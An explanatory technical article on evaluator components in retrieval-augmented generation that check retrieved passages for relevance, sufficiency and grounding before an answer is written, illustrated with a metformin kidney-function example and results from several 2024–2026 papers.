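# Evaluator Agents That Check Retrieved Evidence Before an Answer Is Written

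## What an evaluator checks in a retrieval pipeline, and when

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software searches a collection of documents for text relevant to a question, and a language model writes an answer from the results. The model can therefore use material outside its training, such as a hospital's protocols or last week's regulations, and the user can look up the source. But the source may not support the answer. To check this, a separate component called an evaluator judges the retrieved text or a draft of the answer, and decides what may go forward before the user sees anything. An evaluator that can also choose to run new searches or call other tools is an evaluator agent.

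### From documents to an answer

Before any question arrives, the builder first cuts each document into passages short enough to search. The simplest method cuts after a fixed number of tokens (words or fragments of words), with some overlap between neighbouring passages. Such cuts can split a thought in the middle, as Tang, Li and colleagues note in their review of the field, *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (2026).

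When a question comes in, the retriever scores the passages against it. Sparse search looks for passages that contain the question's terms, which suits names, codes and abbreviations. Dense search turns the question and each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and compares the lists, so it can match a paraphrase. Many systems run both and merge the rankings. A slower and more precise model, the reranker, may then reorder the top passages. Finally, the software puts the question and the top passages into a prompt, and a language model, the generator, writes the answer in a step called synthesis.

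Retrieval scores measure how well a passage matches the question, but even a close match may not answer it. Tang and colleagues write that retrieval returns "candidates, not answers". A retriever set to return the five best passages will return five even when the collection holds no answer, and the generator can then produce an unsupported one. Sending more passages is a poor remedy because models tend to overlook material in the middle of a long prompt.

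### One question and four passages

Suppose a clinician asks whether a patient with an eGFR of 38 may start metformin, a common drug for type 2 diabetes. The eGFR, or estimated glomerular filtration rate, is a measure of how well the kidneys filter blood, in millilitres per minute for a standard body size; lower is worse. It matters here because the kidneys clear metformin from the body, and a build-up raises the risk of lactic acidosis, a rare and sometimes fatal condition. The question and the search result are constructed, but all four passages have their source in real drug labels filed with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA):

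- P1 comes from an old label for the brand Glucophage, FDA's *GLUCOPHAGE® (metformin hydrochloride tablets)*. It rules the drug out in kidney disease, as suggested by abnormal creatinine clearance or by a serum creatinine (a blood test) of at least 1.5 mg/dL in men or 1.4 in women. It gives no eGFR limit.
- P2 is the contraindications section of a current label, A-S Medication Solutions' *METFORMIN HYDROCHLORIDE tablets, for oral use* (2026). A contraindication is a condition that rules a drug out. The only kidney limit in this section is an eGFR below 30.
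- P3, from the same label, covers pharmacokinetics, meaning what the body does with the drug. It reports that weaker kidneys clear metformin more slowly.
- P4 is the same label's section on dosing in kidney impairment. It repeats the limit of 30 and adds that starting metformin at an eGFR between 30 and 45 "is not recommended".

P4 settles the question. Under the current label, starting metformin at an eGFR of 38 is not recommended, but it is not contraindicated. An answer would be close but wrong if it called the drug contraindicated at 38 or applied the rule for patients already taking metformin. Under that rule, the prescriber should weigh the benefit and risk of continuing if the patient's eGFR falls below 45.

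P1 is out of date. FDA (2016) concluded from a review of published studies that metformin is safe in mild kidney impairment and in some patients with moderate impairment, and ordered new labels. It also replaced the creatinine cut-offs with eGFR, which accounts for factors such as age and sex. Clinicians had suspected for years that the old limits were too cautious, according to *Metformin and Chronic Kidney Disease (CKD)*, a page from NIDDK, the US institute for kidney disease research.

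P2, P3 and P4 all come from the same label. A person reading it from the top reaches the advice on starting before the list of contraindications. Once software has split the label into passages, a search can return P2 without P4 and so miss part of the answer, even though the label contains all of it.

### Five properties that can fail separately

People often ask whether an answer "has good sources", but this question combines five different properties. In the metformin passages, any one of them can fail while the other four hold. Two of the cases involve a hypothetical�male patient whose record also shows a serum creatinine of 1.9 mg/dL.

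| Property | What it means | A case in which it alone fails |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | The passage bears on the question | The search returns P3 and P4. P4 settles the matter. P3 concerns the same drug and the same organ but gives no rule on who may start. |
| Sufficiency | The passages together contain everything needed to answer | The search returns only P2. A draft that repeats the limit of 30 is true and well supported, and leaves the clinician without an answer for a patient at 38. |
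| Consistency | The passages agree with one another | The search returns P1 and P4. P1 rules the drug out for this man; P4 advises against starting it. The draft follows P4 and is right. |
| Grounding | The passages support the claim | The search returns P4. The draft answers correctly and adds that FDA ordered the change in 2016. That is true, but nothing in P4 supports it. |
| Truth | The claim is correct | The collection holds only P1. The draft states that current labels rule metformin out for this man. P1 appears to settle the question and supports the draft, but the current label contains no such bar. |

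In practice, one failure often leads to another. Given only P2, a generator may answer that the patient is allowed to start because 38 is above 30. The passages are then insufficient and the answer is also ungrounded, because a ban below 30 does not imply permission above it.

Relevance is also a matter of degree. P3 helps explain why the label has a kidney limit, so a builder who wants answers with reasons might keep it. But a generator could also use P3's clearance figures to build a plausible argument about dosing without ever reaching the actual recommendation. In A-S Medication Solutions' label, the kidneys of healthy adults cleared metformin at an average of 552 mL per minute after one 850 mg dose, compared with 108 in four adults with moderate impairment.

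An evaluator has to do some interpretation before it can test for consistency. P1 and P4 use different measures of kidney function, and no sentence in one directly contradicts a sentence in the other. The disagreement appears only when both rules apply to the same patient.

Truth is the hardest of the five to check, because comparing a draft with its passages can't establish it. If P1 is the only label in the collection, even a perfect grounding check will pass the outdated answer, and searching the same collection further won't help. Tang and colleagues observe that in the systems they examined, the agent chooses its searches but has no control over what the collection contains, because someone assembled it beforehand. Unless the evaluator has access to other sources, keeping the collection current is up to whoever maintains it.

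### Three places for the check

The earliest place for an evaluator is between the search and the writing. There it has the question and the passages, so it can test relevance, sufficiency and consistency, but not grounding, because no claims exist yet. If the search has returned only P2, the evaluator can stop the generator before it jumps from 30 to 38. The simplest systems drop poor passages or try another source, an approach known as corrective retrieval.

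Some systems use the evaluator's verdict to improve the next search. *Critic-R* (2026) describes a critic that gives feedback in ordinary language on what a search returned, which the system uses to refine its query. One version leaves the retriever unchanged, so a builder can add it to an existing search engine. Each further attempt to recover from a bad retrieval takes more computing time.

This is an example of what *SoK* (Mishra, Niroula and colleagues, 2026), a review of systems in which a language model steers its own searches, calls retrieve-reflect-refine. The system retrieves documents, drafts a partial answer, reflects on whether the documents were useful, rewrites the query, and repeats until the evidence looks sufficient or the budget runs out. Because the system drafts as it searches, the line between checking passages and checking drafts is not always sharp. The pattern relies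 heavily on a model's ability to criticise its own work, and models have blind spots and can be over-confident. The system can also keep rewriting the query and getting the same unhelpful documents back.

Even if the evaluator judges the evidence correctly at this stage, it hasn't checked the written answer. For example, it may approve P4, and the generator may then change "not recommended" to "contraindicated".

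To catch that error, an evaluator has to examine the draft answer before the user sees it. It can then use the question and the retrieved passages to test whether each claim is supported. In the pattern Mishra and colleagues describe, the system drafts an answer, extracts the checkable claims, searches for evidence on each one, then revises the text and attaches citations. They recommend it for medicine, law and compliance, where someone may later need to trace a statement to its source. They also list three drawbacks. The process roughly doubles the time to an answer. It doesn't help with a claim if the retriever fails to find the evidence. A system told to cite everything may also attach an irrelevant passage to a claim just to meet the requirement.

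A draft also doesn't show where its content came from. The generator may have answered correctly from its training and found a supporting passage afterwards, and the text would look the same. Tang and colleagues point out that an accurate citation therefore cannot show that the passage caused the answer. To find out, a tester has to remove the passage, or replace it with a contradictory one, and see whether the answer changes.

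Checking a draft claim by claim can also miss omissions. "The label contraindicates metformin below an eGFR of 30" is well grounded, but a clinician whose patient has an eGFR of 38 could easily read it as approval to use the drug. The sentence passes the claim check because nothing in it is wrong. A sufficiency check on P2 would have caught the problem earlier. This is the main reason to use both placements. The first can detect when the search missed evidence, and the second can detect when the generator misused evidence it had. Scoring only the final answer doesn't distinguish between these two faults.

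The third check is an audit after release. An auditor can examine the whole record, including the searches, the rejected passages and the point at which the system stopped, and can compare thousands of answers to find recurring faults. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) presents Sauron, a system that verifies an agent's work from a recorded trace of its actions. Its checker is a call to a language model, so it can reject supported claims or accept unsupported ones, and text that an agent wrote into its own trace can mislead it. It can use only reliably recorded evidence, so builders who want useful audits need to store the passages and discarded drafts along with the final answers. An audit comes too late for the clinician who asked about metformin, because only a check on the passages or the hidden draft can hold back a bad answer.

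### Fixed checks and agents

An evaluator at either of the two earlier points can be as simple as a small classifier that reads a question and a passage and returns "relevant" or "not relevant", after which the software follows a rule that the designer wrote. Tang and colleagues consider a system agentic if the model chooses the next step while the system is running. By that definition, a pipeline that always runs one more web search after a rejection is still fixed, even though it repeats a step, because the designer made that decision in advance.

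Given only P2, a fixed classifier can report that the evidence is insufficient. An agent can also search for advice on starting metformin at an eGFR between 30 and 45, and find P4. Given P1, it can check whether the label has since changed or use a calculator to convert a creatinine result into an eGFR, and with either passage it can stop instead of taking another step.

Mishra and colleagues put this in mathematical form. At each step the system holds a working memory, *M*, which contains the question, the passages so far and any notes. A policy, which in practice is a language model, reads *M* and picks one action from four kinds: retrieve, reason, call a tool, or stop. The designer wants the policy that maximises the expected value of

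*R* − λ × (total cost of the actions taken),

where *R* is the quality of the final answer and λ sets how heavily time and computing count against it. A high λ makes the system stop early. The catch is in *R*, which measures the answer against an ideal response. A live system has no ideal response to consult, so the evaluator's own verdict has to stand in for it. If the evaluator is too easily satisfied, the system stops before it has found P4. If it is too strict, it keeps paying for searches that add nothing.

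Those searches can be slow. Tang and colleagues cite timings from Adaptive-RAG, a system that sorts questions by difficulty. Answering a question took 0.35 seconds with no search, 3.08 seconds with one search, and 27.18 seconds with several rounds. On questions that needed only one search, forcing the longer route took about nine times as long and lowered the F1 score, a measure of overlap with the correct answer, by 3.7 points. The times will have changed with newer models and hardware. The loss of accuracy is the more interesting result, because it means extra searching can make answers worse as well as slower.

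Singh, Ehtesham and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, are more optimistic about speed, writing that agentic designs reduce latency through better workflows. This claim is hard to reconcile with the Adaptive-RAG timings or with the drawbacks they list, including the difficulty of coordinating several agents, higher computing costs and strain under heavy traffic. Their survey includes the evaluator–optimizer loop, in which one component produces a result and another judges it and sends it back for revision, among the standard ways to organise such systems. An agent may save time where it skips a search that a fixed pipeline would have run, but an evaluator that adds rounds of checking will normally make the user wait longer.

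For loops that never reach a satisfactory draft, Mishra and colleagues include a handover to a person, who can clear up an ambiguity or approve the answer. They rate this the safest option for high-stakes work but also the slowest. They warn that tired reviewers may start approving whatever the system sends them.

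## Removing passages that do not help answer the question

Relevance is the first thing to check, because an irrelevant passage can lead a model to a wrong answer even when the model also has the right passage. In *The Distracting Effect*, Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025) gave a language model one irrelevant passage and told it to decline if the passage held no answer. They defined the passage's distracting effect as the probability that the model answered anyway. When they placed passages with an effect above 0.8 next to a passage that contained the answer, accuracy fell by about 6 to 11 points across seven models. The largest model, Llama-3.3-70B, dropped from 81.1% to 75.2%.

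Better search doesn't stop irrelevant passages from distracting the generator. Irrelevant passages that ranked higher were more distracting, and adding a reranker made those near the top even more so. An irrelevant passage that a strong reranker ranks highly looks enough like an answer to mislead the generator too.

### Corrective RAG

In *Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Yan, Gu and colleagues (2024) described what they believed was the first system designed to recover from a bad search. Its evaluator, T5-large, is a language model with 0.77 billion parameters, about a ninth the size of the generator they paired it with. It reads the question together with one passage and returns a score from -1 to 1.

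The training examples came from PopQA, a set of short factual questions about people, places and works. PopQA records which Wikipedia page each question is about. Yan and colleagues gave passages from that page a label of 1 and other search results a label of -1. They acknowledged that a passage from the right page is not always relevant.

A search typically returned ten passages. Two thresholds, 0.59 and -0.99 on PopQA, turned their scores into one label for the whole search:

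- **Correct:** at least one passage scores above 0.59. The system keeps the retrieved text and trims it.
- **Incorrect:** every passage scores below -0.99. The system discards them all, rewrites the question as keywords and searches the web.
- **Ambiguous:** anything in between. The system combines the trimmed text with web results.

The lower threshold is almost at the bottom of the scale, so the system abandons a search only when the evaluator rates every passage as almost certainly useless. Yan and colleagues set the thresholds by experiment and used different ones for other datasets, such as an upper threshold of 0.95 for writing biographies.

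To trim passages, the software splits them into strips of a few sentences each, keeping a passage of one or two sentences as a single strip. The same evaluator scores every strip against the question. The software drops strips that score below -0.5, keeps at most five of the rest, and joins them in order. The generator receives only this shortened text.

With LLaMA-2-7B as the generator, accuracy on PopQA rose from 50.5% to 54.9%. The plain system reached only 52.2% when it was also given web results, so the extra source doesn't explain the whole gain. Trimming mattered more than the three-way decision. Accuracy fell to 49.8% without trimming, slightly below the plain system, whereas removing any one of the three labels lowered it by at most 1.7 points.

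The evaluator, a T5 model, judged PopQA search results correctly 84.3% of the time, against 64.7% for GPT-3.5 Turbo with the best of three prompts. But the evaluator had been trained on PopQA questions, and GPT-3.5 Turbo is an older model, so the comparison is a poor guide to how well a current general model would do.

### What the reproduction found

Yalavarthi (2026), in *Open-Source Reproduction and Explainability Analysis of Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation*, reran the system with the released evaluator and the PopQA thresholds, but replaced the generator with Phi-3-mini and Google with Wikipedia. Accuracy on PopQA was 54.4%, close to the original 54.9%. The baseline, which used only the top passage, reached 51.4%. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the filter added just 0.4 points. These results all come from a single run.

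Yalavarthi obtained the 54.4% accuracy without web search. Adding Wikipedia results for the ambiguous questions raised accuracy on those questions from 19.3% to 23.0%, but overall accuracy fell to 53.2%. These numbers are hard to reconcile, since about 14 more correct answers among the 379 ambiguous questions should have raised the total by a point. The reproduction therefore supports Corrective RAG's filtering but not its use of web search to correct poor retrieval. A commercial search engine might have done better than Wikipedia, which returned nothing for 17.7% of the ambiguous questions.

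Yalavarthi also used SHAP, a method that divides a model's score among the words of its input, and found that the evaluator responds mostly to names. For "What is Henry Feilden's occupation?", the word "Henry" raised the score when the passage was Feilden's Wikipedia article and lowered it when the passage was about mitochondria. A factually correct passage on who directed *Titanic* scored low, which Yalavarthi attributes to a shortage of film titles in the training data. The analysis covers only nine examples, but it fits how Yan and colleagues made their labels. They labeled a passage positive if it came from the right page, whether or not it contained the answer.

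An article can be about the right person without mentioning their religion. For the 40 questions about religion, the evaluator usually labelled the searches correct, but the system answered only 5.0% of the questions correctly.

On ARC-Challenge, the evaluator labeled 88.3% of searches ambiguous. Yalavarthi attributes this to the evaluator's training on questions about named entities. The thresholds may be part of the cause, because Yan and colleagues used a narrower ambiguous band for that dataset, from -0.91 to 0.5.

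### Keeping a distractor or losing the answer

An evaluator that matches names would probably score all four metformin passages well. Suppose the clinician's search returns only P2, which lists contraindications, and P3, which describes how the body handles the drug. P2 names metformin and gives an eGFR limit, so it could easily score above 0.59. Corrective RAG would then label the search correct and not search any further. The generator could misread the ban on metformin below an eGFR of 30 as permission to use it at 38.

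P2 is hard to filter out because it is current, accurate and on topic. An evaluator that checks only whether a passage is relevant to the question would correctly keep P2.

A stricter evaluator may instead remove a passage the answer needs. Suppose the search returns all four passages and the evaluator drops P4, the only one with advice on starting metformin between 30 and 45. The generator never receives that advice, and a later check on the draft won't restore it because that check uses only the passages the evaluator kept. Even if a sufficiency check detects the gap, the system has to search again or go back to the rejected passages. If the evaluator had kept both P2 and P4, the generator might still have been misled, but it would have received the correct advice.

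*Dynamic Context Selection for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes the same trade-off in the number of passages a system keeps. Keeping more raises recall (the share of needed passages that the system keeps) but lowers precision (the share of kept passages that are needed).

A builder can estimate where to draw the line. Let *p* be the probability that a passage is needed, *L* the accuracy lost by discarding a needed passage, and *D* the accuracy lost by keeping a distractor. Discarding is the better bet only when *pL* is smaller than (1 − *p*)*D*, which means

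*p* < *D* / (*D* + *L*).

Amiraz and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. Adding a hard distractor beside the right passage lowered accuracy by 6.7 points. In a separate test with five passages, the model answered 56.7% of questions correctly when a relevant passage was present and 12.8% when none was, a gap of 43.9 points. Based on these figures, the evaluator should discard a passage only if the chance that it is needed is below about 13%. The exact threshold means little, because the two tests used different prompts and the groups with and without a relevant passage contained different questions. But the gap was much larger than the loss from a distractor, so the evaluator should keep a passage when in doubt. An evaluator's raw score is also not a probability, so a builder has to use labelled examples to check how often passages with a given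 score are needed.

### Choosing a selection method

The simplest approach is to score each passage separately. In *A Single Pass Captures the Gain of Document Assessment in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Lee, Eo and colleagues (2026) had a language model rate each passage from 0 to 5 and sent the highest-rated ones to the generator. They held the questions, candidate passages and generator fixed, so any difference came from the selection. One rating per passage beat no filtering on all three of their main benchmarks, averaged over five models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. Rating each passage three times, or adding evaluators for consistency and conflict, took two to three times as many model calls and did not reliably improve the results further.

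The benefit depended on how many passages fitted in the prompt. On CONFLICTS, a benchmark whose web results disagree, filtering raised Llama-3.1-70B's score by 11.4 points when only three passages fitted and by 2.1 points when ten did. But with five passages, filtering lowered Mistral-7B's score on CONFLICTS from 65.8% to 63.7%, although that is a difference of only about five answers out of 237.

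Lee and colleagues also added distractors to the passages for 500 trivia questions. When the distractors came from other questions, filtering passages by rating raised Mistral-7B's accuracy from 71.4% to 78.2%. When a language model wrote them to support a plausible wrong answer, filtering raised accuracy from 41.6% to 47.8%. The gains were similar, but the system was still far less accurate with the fabricated passages.

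A builder can instead have a model compare all the passages and rank them in one call. In principle this suits the metformin case, because a model that reads P2 and P4 together can detect that P4 repeats the limit of 30 and adds to it. Lee and colleagues tested this approach with RankGPT, which ranks passages with a language model, and also tested two cross-encoders, small models that read a question and a passage together and return a score. The table gives Mistral-7B's accuracy in per cent, with five passages in the prompt.

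| Selection method | Conflicting web results (CONFLICTS) | Shared names and misinformation (RAMDocs) | Ordinary Wikipedia search (NQ Open) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 65.8 | 18.2 | 32.6 |
| Language model rates each passage | 63.7 | 20.6 | 33.8 |
| MiniLM cross-encoder | 68.4 | 18.4 | 35.2 |
| BGE cross-encoder | 67.9 | 20.4 | 36.2 |
| RankGPT orders the whole list | 66.2 | 17.0 | 35.8 |

No method was best on every benchmark. The cross-encoders did at least as well as no filter on all of them, without calling a large model. Ordering the whole list helped on ordinary search but did slightly worse than no filter on RAMDocs. Mistral-7B is an old and small model, so a stronger one may be better at comparing passages.

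METEORA selects passages using reasons that a language model writes first. Each reason describes what to look for. For a question about a contract's governing law, one reason was to find provisions on jurisdiction or applicable law. Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025) present METEORA in *Ranking Free RAG*, published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. They built it for fields where someone may need to audit the choice of evidence, and trained the model on pairs of reasons to prefer those that had led to the right passage.

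Software then matches each reason to the most similar passage. It also ranks all the passages by their similarity to the average of the reasons and cuts the list at the first unusually large drop in similarity, so the number of passages kept varies with the question. The software can add the passages next to each chosen one, in case an idea runs across more than one passage. Finally, an evaluator removes passages that contradict well-established facts or earlier passages, or that do not satisfy the stated reasons, but only when it is more than 90% confident.

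The tests used six datasets of contracts, privacy policies, financial reports and research papers. METEORA's average recall was 0.93, against 0.82 for the best of eight other methods, which returned the same number of passages. The advantage was largest on merger agreements averaging about 350,000 tokens, where recall was 0.72 against 0.51. On short financial reports, METEORA's recall was lower, at 0.95 against 0.98. Its average precision was only 0.19, no better than the best alternative, so only about one in five of the passages it kept had been marked as evidence by experts.

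Adding its final evaluator raised average precision slightly, from 0.17 to 0.19, but lowered recall from 0.94 to 0.93. On the merger agreements, recall fell from 0.75 to 0.72.

The reasons also explain less than they may appear to, because in *Ranking Free RAG* the model writes them from the question alone, before it has read any passage, and the software then selects passages by similarity. ICML's plain-language summary instead describes a system that asks for a reason why each piece of evidence is useful. In an example from Saxena and colleagues, the model was asked whether a contract capped liability and sensibly suggested looking for phrases like "shall not exceed". The clause contained those exact words, but the software did not select it, and the answer denied that there was a clear cap. An auditor could see from the record that the reason was sound and the matching had failed, which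 a similarity score alone would not have shown.

Another option is to train an evidence agent together with the rest of the system. Jia, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards*, used three agents: one breaks up the question, one reads the candidates and lists the passages to keep, and one writes the answer. All three share one language model, with a small set of trainable weights for each role. After each answer they receive the same reward,

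*R* = α × F1 − λ × *H*,

where F1 measures overlap with the correct answer, *H* is an estimate from 0 to 1 of the risk that the answer is false, and α and λ set the weight of each. A small network calculates *H* from the strength of the signals in the model's attention heads, the parts that pass information between words. It learned from pairs of true and false answers to general-knowledge questions, so it never compares the answer with the passages directly.

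With Qwen3-8B as the shared model, 21.24% of answers on the RAGTruth benchmark contained unsupported claims, down from 31.98% for the best earlier multi-agent system. The evidence agent contributed only a little to this improvement. When Jia and colleagues stopped its reward training and left it at its starting ability, the average of their main accuracy measures fell by 1.2 points, compared with 4.2 points when they did the same to the answer-writing agent.

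The reward may also teach the system to guess when the passages do not contain the answer. In one training example, none of the passages gave the cause of a woman's death. The system answered "not mentioned", and the network rated this as high risk and reduced the reward. Jia and colleagues present this as a correct detection because the reference answer was "stroke", but "not mentioned" was the honest answer given those passages.

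For most builders, the sensible place to start is a cross-encoder or a single rating per passage with a lenient cut-off. METEORA is worth testing on very long documents. Training an evidence agent takes much more work for a small measured gain. A builder with access to specialists, such as clinicians, could instead train a filter on their judgements.

### Answers spread over several passages

Except for whole-list ordering and the trained agent, these methods judge passages largely one at a time, which fails when the answer needs two passages together. Suppose the clinician's patient has a serum creatinine result but no eGFR. Answering the question then requires both P4 and a passage with the formula for converting creatinine to eGFR. If the formula passage never mentions metformin, it looks irrelevant when scored alone against a question about metformin, and a filter may discard it.

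Bacellar (2026), in *BridgeRAG*, gives the simpler example of the question "Who is the spouse of the actor who played the Terminator?" An evaluator that scores each passage against the question alone gives a higher score to one about the film than to the needed passage, which is about Maria Shriver and names Arnold Schwarzenegger, who is not named in the question. BridgeRAG therefore gives the evaluator the top passage from a first search, here Schwarzenegger's biography, along with the question and each new candidate. On questions with several plausible chains of this kind, this raised the share of needed passages in the top five by 2.55 points over scoring against the question alone. On other types of question, the change was close to zero.

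Song and Lee (2026), in *Scoring a Set, Not Summing Passage Scores*, go further and give one score to a whole set of passages. They trained their models on sets known to be complete, and on altered copies with a distractor added, a needed passage removed, or a needed passage replaced by a distractor. The models learned to rank a complete set first, then a complete set with a distractor, then an incomplete set. This order reflects Song and Lee's view that a generator can often tolerate some extra text but may be unable to finish its reasoning without a required passage.

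Thirty candidates can form more than a billion sets, so a fast model explores promising combinations and a slower one reranks the best. The approach's advantage was largest when more steps separated the question from the evidence, and it worked best when combined with ordinary passage scores. But it can only rank sets made from what the search returned. If the conversion formula is missing, P4 alone may rank first, and the clinician still can't apply its limits to a creatinine result.

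## Testing whether the passages contain enough to answer

Even the best passages that a filter picks from the search results may lack the answer. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, gave a definition that an evaluator can test. Passages are sufficient for a question if and only if some answer to the question is plausible given the information in them. Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026), in *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, phrase the same test as whether a diligent reader could answer from the passages alone.

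"Plausible" means that the answer is of the right kind, such as a place if the question asks for a birthplace. It doesn't have to be true, so an evaluator can apply the test to a live question whose correct answer nobody has supplied. But outdated passages can pass, as the old metformin label (P1) would for the patient with a serum creatinine of 1.9 mg/dL.

A reader may combine facts from the passages but may not assume a link that the passages don't state. Knowing that Bob's mother was born in New York doesn't establish where Bob was born, unless the passages add that his mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York. Joren and colleagues also count passages as insufficient if they are inconclusive or contradictory, or if they lack specialist knowledge that the question requires.

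Suppose the clinician's search returns P1, P2 and P3 but misses P4. The clinician gave an eGFR of 38, so P1's creatinine limits don't apply. From P2's limit of 30, a diligent reader can conclude that the current label doesn't forbid the drug at 38, but can't tell whether it advises starting the drug. The passages are insufficient, even though "yes, because 38 is above 30" may sound plausible.

### Using a language model as the rater

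To apply the test to thousands of questions, Joren and colleagues used Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro as an automatic rater. Their prompt includes one worked example. They instructed the model to list the smaller questions a reader would have to settle first, including hidden assumptions and any arithmetic, answer each one, and then give a verdict of 1 or 0.

The rater matched human labels on 93.0% of 115 questions, or 87.0% without the worked example. The set was deliberately hard, with many passages that named the right person or place but didn't settle the question. With the example, the rater's precision and recall were equal, which implies that its eight errors split evenly between passing insufficient passages and failing sufficient ones. Because the set was so small, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 87% to 96%.

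Two simpler checks did worse even though they could use the reference answer. Searching the passages for the answer's exact words gave 80.9%, and an entailment model, which decides whether one text follows from another, gave 82.6%. FLAMe, a 24-billion-parameter model trained for rating, reached 87.8% without the reference answer. But it could read only short inputs, so the software split the passages into 1,600-token chunks and labeled the whole set sufficient if any one chunk was. This method will miss an answer that depends on facts in two chunks.

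### Why the generator is a poor judge of its own evidence

Without a rater, the generator may not decline to answer when the passages are insufficient. Rashtchian and Juan (2025) report in *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*, a summary of the same research, that Google's Gemma model answered 10.2% of questions wrongly with no passages and 66.1% wrongly with insufficient ones. Some of that increase may come from harder questions. In the breakdowns Joren and colleagues publish, the figures without passages cover a whole dataset, while those for insufficient passages cover only the questions whose passages failed the test.

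Other models also answered more often when given passages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions without passages and 52% with them, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100% to 18.6%. Part of that change is welcome, since many of the passages contained the answer.

The strongest models Joren and colleagues tested still answered correctly 35% to 62% of the time when the passages were insufficient. Often they had learned the answer in training. Sometimes they guessed a yes-or-no question correctly, or the passages supplied the one fact they lacked. Joren and colleagues therefore advise against refusing to answer every time the rater finds the passages insufficient. They used the rating together with the generator's confidence in its answer to predict which answers would be wrong, and let the builder choose the cut-off for refusing. At best, this raised accuracy on the answered questions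 by more than 10% over using confidence alone. For Gemma on MuSiQue, a set of questions that need facts from several passages, adding the rating gave no improvement. The gain also matters less to a clinician who needs to trace every answer to a label, because a correct guess can't be traced to one.

Chen and colleagues instructed 12 open models, with 135 million to 32 billion parameters, to reply "unanswerable" if the documents lacked the answer. They gave each model 300 questions with sufficient passages and 300 with insufficient ones. The models still answered between 40.0% and 99.3% of the insufficient cases, and they refused up to 29.7% of the sufficient ones.

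Phi-4 answered the fewest insufficient cases, 40.0%, but also refused 18.3% of the sufficient ones. The largest model, Qwen3-32B, answered 48.7% of the insufficient cases and refused 11.7% of the sufficient ones. These are all small models by late-2026 standards, so a leading commercial model may well do better.

### RINSE and its three readers

Chen and colleagues built RINSE (short for "Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence") to judge sufficiency before the generator runs. They identify three ways in which evidence falls short. The passages may leave out part of what the question asks about. They may stay on topic without offering anything that could serve as an answer. Or the necessary facts may be scattered, so that no passage is enough by itself and only a joint reading shows whether the set is complete. RINSE has one component, called a reader, for each:

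- The content reader cuts the question into short overlapping windows and looks for the best match for each window in any passage. It compares shared words, giving rare words more weight, and also uses a small reranker. The score drops when part of the question has no good match.
- The span reader is a small question-answering model. In each passage it looks for a stretch of text that it prefers to the option "no answer", and it returns the largest margin it finds.
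- The latent reader runs the question and the five top-ranked passages through Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model, in a single pass. It doesn't ask for a verdict. It takes the model's internal state after the last token and measures how far that state lies along the direction that separated sufficient from insufficient sets in training.

The readers use different scales, and their scores tend to rise with the number of passages, because more text offers more chances of a match. For a question *q* and a set of passages *E*, RINSE corrects for both and adds the results:

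*s*(*q*, *E*) = Σᵣ [*h*ᵣ(*q*, *E*) − *c*ᵣ(|*E*|) − μᵣ] / σᵣ

The sum runs over the three readers *r*, and *h*ᵣ is a reader's raw score. The size correction *c*ᵣ is the score that a set of |*E*| passages would typically get:

*c*ᵣ(|*E*|) = αᵣ + βᵣ log(1 + |*E*|)

Chen and colleagues fit α and β to the training data. μᵣ and σᵣ are the mean and standard deviation of the corrected scores in training. Suppose the span reader gives a raw score of 6, μᵣ is 0 and σᵣ is 2. The reader's score adds 1 to the total if sets of that size typically score 4, and subtracts 0.5 if they typically score 7.

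The training sets had at most 22 passages, but some test sets had 120, and the formula overcorrected when extended to sets that large. For the span and latent readers, Chen and colleagues therefore added unrelated passages to the training sets to learn how scores grow as sets get larger. This and a change to the latent reader's training raised RINSE's result on the test with the largest sets from 0.673 to 0.773.

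Those results are pairwise accuracies. Each pair contains a sufficient and an insufficient case built from the same example, and accuracy is the share of pairs in which the sufficient case scores higher. Ties count as half, so guessing gives 0.5. The table compares RINSE with Self-RAG, whose relevance critic was the best of ten earlier methods, and with GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI model given the rater prompt from Joren and colleagues.

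| Test set | How the insufficient case differs | RINSE | Self-RAG | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | Same passage, with a question it can't answer | 0.684 | 0.752 | 0.799 |
| Recent Wikipedia articles | Same passage, with a question it can't answer | 0.973 | 0.939 | 0.864 |
| HotpotQA | A distractor replaces a needed passage | 0.853 | 0.696 | 0.764 |
| MuSiQue | The passages lack the answer to one step | 0.813 | 0.759 | 0.788 |
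| NeoQA (invented news) | A needed article is missing | 0.773 | 0.644 | 0.676 |
| IIRC (incomplete articles) | Question and passages may both differ | 0.926 | 0.688 | 0.813 |
| Average | | 0.837 | 0.746 | 0.784 |

RINSE's weakest result, 0.684, is slightly above GPT-6 Luna's weakest, 0.676. RINSE took a median of 36.5 milliseconds per question on one GPU, less than the median time any of the 12 generators took to write a short answer. The slowest 5% of questions, however, took RINSE about 600 milliseconds or more.

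The averages of RINSE and GPT-6 Luna are not directly comparable. GPT-6 Luna answered only yes or no, so its pairwise accuracy is the average of how often it accepts sufficient cases and how often it rejects insufficient ones. Its 0.784 therefore measures actual decisions. RINSE's 0.837 measures how well it orders two versions of the same example, but a live system has only one version and needs a cut-off that works across unrelated questions.

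Chen and colleagues tested such a cut-off, using RINSE to decide whether to call each of the 12 generators. On average, the generators answered 51.1% of insufficient cases, down from 63.6%, and 78.3% of sufficient cases, down from 86.1%. RINSE thus blocked about a fifth of the answers it should have blocked and about one in eleven of those it should have let through. This is a modest result given RINSE's pairwise accuracy of 0.837.

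RINSE looks more useful for choosing between two searches. Chen and colleagues collected 3,149 pairs of real search results in which only one result contained all the needed passages. Each pair had five passages from a keyword search and five from an embedding search. RINSE averaged 0.813, compared with 0.674 for Self-RAG and 0.800 for GPT-6 Luna. A builder who already runs both kinds of search could use RINSE to pick the better result.

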